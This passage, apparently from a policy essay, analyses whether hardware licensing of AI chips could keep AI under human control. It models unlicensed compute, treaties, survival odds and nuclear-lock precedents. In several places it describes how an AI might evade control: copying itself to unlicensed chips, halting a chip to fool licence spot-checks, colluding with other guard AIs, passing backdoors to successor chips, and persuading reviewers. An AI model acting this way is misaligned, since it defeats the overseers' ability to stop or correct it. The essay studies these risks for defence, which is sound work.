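Estimates for developing suitable hardware range from 18 months to four years, plus about four more years for wide deployment. If work had started in December 2026, licensed chips would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, in the later part of the range from Petrie and Aarne's figures.

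The rapid growth of AI computing power makes chip licensing easier to deploy in one respect. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, no chips wore out, and every new chip needed a licence from a certain day, the older chips would make up 40 per cent of total computing power after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three. Licensing could cover more than 97 per cent within four years without anyone giving up an old chip.

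But at the same rate of growth, the stock of unlicensed chips would be four times as large after 18 months of development and 39 times as large after four years. Waiting for a perfect design could so leave about ten times as much unlicensed computing power as accepting the earliest workable one. This is a good reason to begin with firmware licences, despite their weaknesses, while engineers develop something stronger.

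The percentages can also give a false sense of safety. After four years, the unlicensed 3 per cent would be all the chips that existed on the day licensing began, including those that had trained the best models of the time. Those chips could train such models again, and could do much more with better methods.

### The 5 per cent that catches up

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research for Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, OpenAI's model o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04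 cents a question.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the world's computing power is unlicensed, and that the computing power needed for a given capability falls as fast as this cost, 13-fold a year. A capability that first took all the world's computing power would be within reach of the unlicensed chips once it needed 20 times less. That would take log 20 ÷ log 13 = 1.17 years, or about 14 months.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares and slower rates. Roodman and Bye found that two years after a model first reached a given score, the cost of that score was still falling 4.7-fold a year. The slowest rate, 2.5-fold, is the one Aguirre cites for the fall in computation needed for image recognition.

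| Unlicensed share of computing power | Delay at 13-fold a year | Delay at 4.7-fold a year | Delay at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 11 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 5 per cent | 14 months | 23 months | 39 months |
| 1 per cent | 22 months | 36 months | 60 months |
| 0.1 per cent | 32 months | 54 months | 90 months |

At the fastest rate, raising coverage from 95 to 99 per cent removes four-fifths of the unlicensed chips but adds less than eight months, and each further tenfold reduction in the unlicensed share adds only 11 months. Slowing the spread of efficient methods may therefore help more than finding the last few chips, because a 5 per cent unlicensed share takes longer to matter at the slowest rate than a 0.1 per cent share does at the fastest.

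These delays are only illustrations. The 13-fold figure measures the cost of running a model, not of training it, and a model can be cheap to run because its developer spent a lot on training. People with a few unlicensed chips might be unable to produce such a model, though they could run a stolen copy. The fall in cost also reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins, neither of which makes an existing chip faster. The tests did not measure the abilities that would make an AI dangerous, such as hacking or deceiving people.

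The calculation also assumes that somebody can combine all the unlicensed chips and knows the latest methods. Smugglers and small companies would struggle with both. An AI that had escaped from a leading laboratory might bring the methods with it. Catching up could also take less than 14 months, because the cost of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye estimate that this cost initially falls 75-fold a year, which would shorten the delay to about eight months.

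After 14 months, the licensed chips would benefit from the same improvements, and there would be more of them, so the unlicensed AI would still be behind. How much this lead helps depends on the danger. A lead of a year or so helps against hacking if defenders use that time to repair their systems with better AI. It helps less against dangers that persist however advanced everyone else is, such as an AI able to design a deadly virus. Against these, incomplete coverage does little more than give people time to prepare.

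### Large clusters, few factories and ageing chips

Advocates of hardware controls can reply that a dangerous amount of computing power would be hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA B200 chips, each rated at up to 1,000 watts, would use 100 megawatts before cooling. A power company would notice such a customer, and satellites could photograph the building. This is a strong reply for the largest training runs today, but finding a data centre is easier than counting the chips in it. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA's inspections found only about 86,000, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Megaspeed says it complies with export rules.

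Efficiency gains gradually weaken this reply. If computing requirements fell 13-fold a year, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 7,700 in a year, 600 in two years and 46 in three. At 2.5-fold a year, it would still take 6,400 chips after three years, which would be much easier to detect than 46. Running a finished model on 100 chips takes only about 100 kilowatts, and far too many buildings use that much power for inspectors to search them all.

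The concentration of chipmaking is a better long-term safeguard. TSMC and ASML could in principle keep unlicensed designs of the most advanced chips out of production. The Match Act, which congressional leaders have also agreed to add to the defence bill, would tighten limits on the machines that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may sell to China. Eastland reports that an earlier version would have banned the two companies' engineers from servicing restricted machines already in China, but that they will now need American permission to do so. Servicing matters because a factory that cannot maintain its machines will eventually stop producing.

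AI is likely to erode this advantage. It could help engineers get better results from older machines, trace the causes of defective chips, and do maintenance that now depends on the manufacturer's specialists. It could also help a new company design an accelerator without experienced staff. Building a factory would still take time, since people or robots would have to construct it and obtain precise equipment and very pure materials. But the new factory would not have to match TSMC. If its chips did a tenth of the work of the best ones, using ten times as many would make up the difference, though they would consume much more electricity. Eleven months of efficiency gains at the 13-fold annual rate would also make up the difference.

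Older chips will also wear out, but probably too slowly to help. Data centres usually replace chips because newer ones are better, but owners who wanted to avoid licences would have a reason to keep the old ones. Suppose a tenth of the remaining unlicensed chips failed each year. After five years 59 per cent would still work, and if efficiency improved only 2.5-fold a year, each could do what had taken almost 100 chips at the start. Together, the surviving chips could do nearly 60 times as much as the whole original stock could at the start.

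### What a treaty could add

A treaty could cover the chips and factories that American law cannot. Its members would agree to build only licensed accelerators and to register older ones. The United States and China would be essential members, since together they have received 82 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022. Without China, at least 10 per cent would remain outside the treaty, which corresponds to a delay of 11 to 30 months in the table.

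Registering chips would work much like accounting for nuclear material. Inspectors would take the number of chips each factory had made, subtract those that owners could show them or prove they had destroyed, and look for the rest. The Commerce Department could start now with exported chips. The March text of the Chip Security Act would let it record where each exported chip is and who uses it, although Rehman notes that this part is optional. The treaty could also provide payments to owners who exchange unlicensed chips for licensed ones, though these would probably attract more honest owners than smugglers.

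Small gaps in the records would matter, however. If records covered 99 per cent of the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, 220,000 would be unrecorded. At the speed assumed above, these could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 13 days. The sooner governments start, the fewer chips they will have to trace, because the stock is growing quickly. Tracing will also be easier while people still remember who bought what.

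A stricter treaty could close advanced factories altogether, or let them make only replacements. This would stop the supply of new unlicensed chips, and inspectors could check it more easily than the contents of millions of servers because there are so few factories. But it would also end the growth that makes older chips a shrinking share of the total. If a tenth of the world's computing power was unlicensed when the factories closed, the share would stay at about a tenth until inspectors found the chips. Closing the factories therefore makes most sense if the aim is to stop anyone from building more capable AI, and less sense if the aim is to keep licensed AI ahead so that it can help with defence.

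More capable AI would make a treaty both easier and harder to enforce. It could help inspectors compare customs records, power use and satellite images, and notice a missing shipment sooner. But it would also give governments more to gain from a hidden cluster, and an AI might offer to help conceal one. As training methods became more efficient, inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. The treaty's members could slow this down by restricting research into such methods, or at least its publication, but research is much harder to inspect than a factory.

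## Could human control secured this way last indefinitely?

Unlicensed chips, flawed hardware and deceived signers could each end human control in any year, and a small yearly risk becomes large over a long enough period. If h is the chance of an irreversible failure in one year, the chance of avoiding one for T years is (1 − h)^T. At 1 per cent a year, human control would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

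| Yearly risk of irreversible failure | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 35 per cent | 0.003 per cent | Practically zero |
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.004 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

Nobody knows which row best describes hardware licensing. Cutting the risk to a tenth makes control last about ten times as long, but if the risk stays constant, however small it is, control will eventually fail.

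### What lasting for ever would require

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, works out when anything, from a computer file to a civilisation, could survive indefinitely. The yearly risk has to fall fast enough that all the future risks add up to a finite total. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent. The total is 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10 per cent, and the chance of never failing is about 90 per cent. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of human lifespans, gives the same rule. Statisticians sometimes call the chance of never failing the cure fraction.

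Control would not last indefinitely if the yearly risk of losing it fell too slowly. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third, and so on, the sum of the yearly risks would grow without limit and control would eventually fail, though probably not for a very long time. It would have a 93 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and an 87 per cent chance of lasting a million. Lasting forever is therefore a stricter standard than anyone needs in practice.

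Nobody could confirm that this standard had been met, either. In the first example, the yearly risk after a century would be about one in 3.8 million, and a hundred years without a failure would be no evidence that the risk was that low.

Adding safeguards is one way to reduce the risk. Eubanks imagines someone who keeps data on a hard drive with a 50 per cent chance of failing each year. If they add another such drive every year and replace any that fail, the data has a 29 per cent chance of surviving for ever. People could similarly keep adding ways to stop an AI, such as another signature scheme or a separate switch on the power supply. But the 29 per cent figure assumes that the drives fail independently. If one event could destroy them all, and its yearly chance never fell, the data would have no chance of surviving for ever.

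Eubanks's example of such an event is a giant comet. For licensing, an equivalent event might be a world war or a flaw shared by every chip. A constant risk of 0.01 per cent a year, added to the falling risk in the first example, would reduce the chance of lasting a thousand years to 82 per cent and of ten thousand years to 33 per cent.

Some constant risk seems likely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, argue that occasional malfunctions are difficult to rule out in advance, even in AI with good aims. Once AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a catastrophe, they write, society has to hold the danger in "perennial suspension" by indefinitely maintaining testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

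The risk might rise as people get used to a system. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes an AI that can only give advice, but gains influence as its user stops questioning its answers. A safety check at launch goes out of date because the AI's answers change how much the user trusts it. If the yearly risk started at 0.1 per cent and grew by a twentieth each year, the chance of lasting a century would be only 7 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the risk started ten times higher, at 1 per cent, and stayed there.

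### What repair adds

Human control can survive a breach if people catch and reverse it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a breach each year. If no breach can be reversed, control has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If people reverse nine breaches in ten, the yearly risk of irreversible failure falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of lasting a century rises to 90 per cent. Reversing 99 in 100 would raise it to 99 per cent. Practising repairs may be easier than preventing breaches, and the measures needed are fairly ordinary: spare keys, guards who can cut the power by hand, and staff who have rehearsed doing so.

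This calculation is weak because the AI could affect both how often breaches happen and whether people can repair them. A capable AI would prefer a breach that people could not reverse, such as copying itself to unlicensed chips before anyone noticed. If more capable AI raised the chance of a breach to 10 per cent a year, and people reversed only half of the breaches, the chance of human control lasting a century would be 0.6 per cent.

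*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes a quick, open takeover from an accumulation of weaknesses that eventually reaches a trigger point. Repair can help most with the accumulation, which gives more warning, provided that people look for damage while everything still seems to work. The signers could withhold licences from a random 1 per cent of chips each month and check that those chips stop working. If an AI had freed 100 chips from licensing, there would be a 63 per cent chance that the first month's sample included at least one of them. But an AI that noticed the missing licence could pass the test by halting the chip itself, so surprise inspections of the hardware would still be necessary.

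### Stable control and permanent loss

Human control could at best be very stable. It can't be an absorbing state, which is one that a system has no chance of leaving. Even in the example where control has a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever, it could end in any particular year.

Loss of control might be permanent, because an AI in charge could stop people from taking control back. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that power-seeking by an AI greatly complicates efforts to regain control. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three last resorts that the United States might try alone against an AI that had spread around the world: setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing another AI to hunt the first.

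Neither electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown, nor a second AI built to hunt the first looks like a reliable way to stop an AI that has escaped human control. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with strong electromagnetic pulses would take about 150 nuclear detonations. Metal-clad buildings could weaken the pulses tenfold, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. The internet has too many alternative routes to shut down completely, and people would need it themselves. The hunting AI might also get out of control. Licensing would be far less destructive, but it could stop an AI only while the AI still depended on licensed chips.

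Definitions of loss of control disagree about whether it is permanent. According to Stix and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat it as irreversible, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues sort cases by severity and how hard they are to stop. Their worst category, "strict" loss of control, covers human extinction, which is certainly permanent. Short of extinction, people might regain control if the AI broke down, lost a conflict with another AI or chose to give it back.

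How much of the time people remain in control over the long run depends heavily on their chance of regaining control after a loss. Suppose that they lose control with a probability of 1 per cent a year and regain it with a probability of 10 per cent a year. They would be in control about 91 per cent of the time. If the yearly chance of regaining it were 0.01 per cent, they would be in control about 1 per cent of the time, and if it were zero, they would eventually lose control permanently.

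### Copying the rules without error

The fullest case that an institution could last almost indefinitely is "AGI and Lock-In", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It argues that a sufficiently powerful institution could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, had listed this kind of stability among the weakest parts of his own argument, partly because he had no detailed technical report to support it.

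Human institutions change because their members die, their successors want different things, and people reinterpret the founding documents. Computers can at least avoid losing information. Suppose each stored bit has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping between checks. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value for each bit, the chance that a given bit is wrong falls to about three in a million. With five copies, it falls to one in 100 million. With 11 copies, the chance of losing any bit of a one-megabyte rulebook would be about one in 270 million at each check.

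Adding copies over time could make the total future risk finite, so this part of the system meets Eubanks's condition. Storing the copies far apart would protect them from local disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would also preserve AI systems that understood the institution's goals. If a working AI drifted from those goals, the others could restore it from a stored copy.

A rule such as "stop without a valid licence" could last a very long time under hardware-enabled authorization. "Keep humans in control" is harder to preserve because its meaning can change even if its wording doesn't. For example, future officials might have to decide whether a person who accepts every suggestion from a brain implant is in control. If an AI interpreted the rule for them, it would have considerable power over the answer.

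The argument also makes exceptions for worldwide catastrophes and intelligent opposition. These exceptions are minor for an institution that already commands the most capable AI, but they are central for hardware licensing, because the hardware has to withstand intelligent opposition from an AI.

Using AI to enforce the rules creates a further problem, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in *Option control*. If only superintelligent AIs can stop another superintelligence from taking over, the AIs guarding against it could instead cooperate with it to take over. Adding more guards would not necessarily help, because they might all cooperate. People could still lose control even if the guards acted without coordinating.

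Hardware avoids part of this problem because a security block has no aims and cannot conspire. But someone has to design the next block, inspect the factories and apply the signing rules. If AI does this work because it wants people to stay in control, the arrangement depends at least as much on the AI's aims as on the hardware. If those aims are slightly wrong, error correction will preserve the mistake too.

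### Renewing the hardware

Chips wear out, so the mechanism would have to be built into each new generation of them. If data centres replaced their chips every five years, a century of control would take 20 generations. If each replacement carried a 1 per cent chance that the new chips would omit the mechanism or fatally weaken it, the chance of it surviving all 20 would be 82 per cent. If the risk at each replacement were 5 per cent, the chance would be 36 per cent.

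AI will probably design most of those generations, and a flaw could pass from one to the next. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a similar attack on compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's text into working software. He explained how someone could alter a compiler so that it secretly added a backdoor to later versions of itself, with no trace in the text of those versions. A chip-design AI that helped build its own successor could pass on a weakness in much the same way.

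The best protection is to change as little as possible. Engineers could reuse the same small, proven security block in each new chip, unless an advance in mathematics forced them to replace its signature scheme. They could also keep old design tools and a simple proof checker out of the AI's reach, and compare their results with those from the newest tools. But as chips became more complex, it would get harder to make sure that nothing else on the chip could bypass the block.

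Replacing chips also lets engineers remove flaws that they cannot repair in finished chips. A data centre that replaced its chips every two years would remove a known flaw sooner than one that replaced them every ten, but it would have five times as many chances to introduce a new flaw. Frequent replacement makes sense if most flaws come to light in use, but not if the designers are the greater danger.

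Governments also have to keep supporting the licensing system. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One obstacle is that a state's intentions can change, either because new leaders take office or because existing ones change their minds. A leader might sincerely support limits on AI while the country is weak, then abandon them when AI offers overwhelming power. If each new US administration had a 2 per cent chance of permanently ending the licensing system, the system would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving a century of four-year terms. If it also depended on a second government that changed as often and posed the same risk, the chance would fall to 36 per cent.

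Halting by default offers some protection if a war kills the signers or destroys their keys, because the AI on licensed chips would then stop. But people who lost their hospitals and banks in the shutdown would have good reason to build chips without the lock.

### The precedent of nuclear locks

For decades, governments have used permissive action links, which are hardware locks inside nuclear weapons that stop anyone from arming them without a code from a higher authority. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons held in NATO countries, where the United States worried that an ally or a rogue officer might use a weapon without permission. Engineers have since replaced the early mechanical locks with electronic ones, and later types shut out anyone who enters too many wrong codes.

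The locks have remained in use through many changes of government and several generations of equipment, and nobody is publicly known to have detonated a nuclear weapon without authority. This is encouraging evidence that a state can maintain such a system, but much weaker evidence that the system would last indefinitely. Even if the locks alone had prevented unauthorized detonations, 64 years without a failure would be statistically consistent with a yearly risk as high as 4.6 per cent. A system with that risk would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a century.

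Armed forces have also resisted locks that might slow them down. The US Navy did not use them on its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch, though the Air Force denies it.

The comparison with AI chips fails in several ways. Unlike an AI, a nuclear weapon cannot look for flaws in its own lock or talk to the officer who holds the code. The United States has a few thousand warheads, all under military guard, whereas companies own millions of AI chips and keep replacing them. Above all, a nuclear lock almost never has to open, whereas the signers in Petrie's example of a million chips would issue two billion licences a day, each a chance to approve something by mistake. A country loses little by keeping its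 nuclear weapons locked in peacetime, but it would immediately lose the work of any AI chips it stopped.

### Do physical limits make control possible?

Vermeer and Heitzenrater base their case for safeguards on the physical and mathematical limits that bind even a superintelligence. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray radio signals and adopt post-quantum cryptography. Finally they use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, the encrypted text could equally stand for any message of that length, so no amount of intelligence can reveal the right one.

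This is a good argument about the message, but AIvan could still read the message over Alice's shoulder. The secret-bit licences in Petrie's design have the same strength, and the same weakness if a technician copies the bits. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that perfect defence may be impossible. They want defences that take an AI time and effort to overcome, and that make people more likely to detect an attack and respond. RAND, their employer, still treats the matter as open. Its *Planning and Preparedness* asks what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligence.

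Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and points out that nobody has proved the problem solvable even in principle. He argues, for example, that an AI that must follow every order exactly will fail if someone orders it to disobey, whether or not it obeys that order.

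That paradox hardly threatens a chip that stops when it has no licence. It proves that no machine can carry out every possible order, but licensing only requires the chip to stop, which it does when no order arrives. Yampolskiy's broader claim is more relevant. He describes attempts to limit what an AI can do, including shut-off mechanisms, as "at best temporary safety measures". He thinks AI can be made safer, but never completely safe.

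In terms of the survival model, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope to make the yearly risk small, and Yampolskiy denies that it can be zero. Both could be right, but they disagree about whether a small risk is good enough. Yampolskiy writes that where humanity's existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is too strong, since most people would think it well worth reducing the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But he is right that a safeguard with a constant yearly risk cannot be a permanent answer.

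### Hardware as a way to buy time

Even if hardware-enabled authorization cannot secure human control indefinitely, it may last until people have something better. Carlsmith argues in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that restricting what an AI can do is most promising before superintelligence. He thinks that by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence, people will probably also need a mature science of shaping what an AI wants.

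Suppose that licensing had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year and that researchers needed 20 years to develop reliable ways of giving AI good aims. Control would have an 82 per cent chance of lasting those 20 years. If the new methods then had a 90 per cent chance of working for ever, the overall chance would be about 74 per cent. With the hardware alone, control would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and no chance of lasting for ever.

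The calculation depends on researchers using the time well. If they made no progress, another 20 years would only add 20 years of risk. Licensing could also make people complacent, since politicians have less reason to fund research into an AI's aims if the AI seems to be safely under control. A government that adopted licensing as a temporary measure should therefore fund that research from the start, and shouldn't allow more dangerous AI merely because the chips have locks.

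Aguirre would use the time differently, to develop human-controlled AI tools instead of superintelligence. He leaves open the possibility that humanity will one day choose to build more independent systems, once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. He wants humanity as a whole to make this irreversible decision deliberately. On this view, the hardware has to last until people are ready to decide, which could take decades or centuries.

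Patell and Guest similarly argue that a rival state may only need to believe that an American promise of restraint will last until the strategic situation changes, not forever. A licensing treaty might likewise be worth signing even if nobody expected it to last the century.

### Giving control away

People might also give up control even if the authorization hardware keeps working. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes managers handing decisions to AI because competitors who do so are faster and cheaper. As AI speeds up the work, people need more AI to keep up. An army without AI could not match one that uses it. Eventually, shutting down AI could be like shutting down a country's power grid, which is possible in theory but would do immense harm.

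The signers would still hold the keys, but withholding a licence would be so disruptive that they could hardly do it. They might lengthen licences from hours to months to avoid interruptions, then let a computer renew them without a human decision. Each step could be legal, popular and sensible on its own.

Even a small competitive disadvantage matters over a long period. If careful human review held one country's economic growth to 3 per cent a year while a less careful rival grew at 5 per cent, the rival's economy would double relative to the careful country's in 36 years. Applying the same licensing rules to both countries would remove some of this pressure, but both would still be tempted to loosen the rules together, especially if their voters enjoyed the growth.

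*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of observing, deciding and acting, and enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. A licence lets people act, but only by renewing it or refusing to. If refusing would wreck the economy, they lose that option and can only renew.

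Governments could keep the second response practical by requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to show each year that they can operate for a few days without licensed AI. They could test this by stopping some of the chips on a planned date. These exercises would be expensive and unpopular, but without them nobody would know whether the signers could still refuse authorization.

### Would permanence be desirable?

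A lock that later generations cannot change would preserve its makers' mistakes. If the most powerful governments of 1800 had been able to fix their laws forever, slavery would still be legal in much of the world and hardly any women could vote. Today's governments presumably have blind spots too, some of which may concern AI.

Chin and colleagues define control to include people's ability to change their goals as well as pursue them, so an unchangeable lock would itself be a loss of control. They also point out that one group may be in control when another is not. A licensing system could last for centuries while serving a single government or company, in which case most people would have lost control even though humans still held all the keys.

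If a future AI had interests that deserved moral weight, permanent human control could also be a serious injustice to it. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who observes that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not. Another philosopher, Vacek, replies that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable. The two positions are compatible if people keep the power to stop a dangerous AI and remain free to grant other AIs more independence.

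One way to allow for mistakes is to make the power to stop AI very hard to abolish, but require people to reconsider the other rules at fixed intervals. However, every review gives an AI an opportunity to persuade people to give up too much control. If there were a review every ten years, and each had a 1 per cent chance of ending human control by mistake, the reviews alone would reduce the chance of that control lasting a century by about 10 percentage points. That risk seems worth taking to avoid making one generation's judgement permanent, provided that no single review can abolish the power to stop AI.
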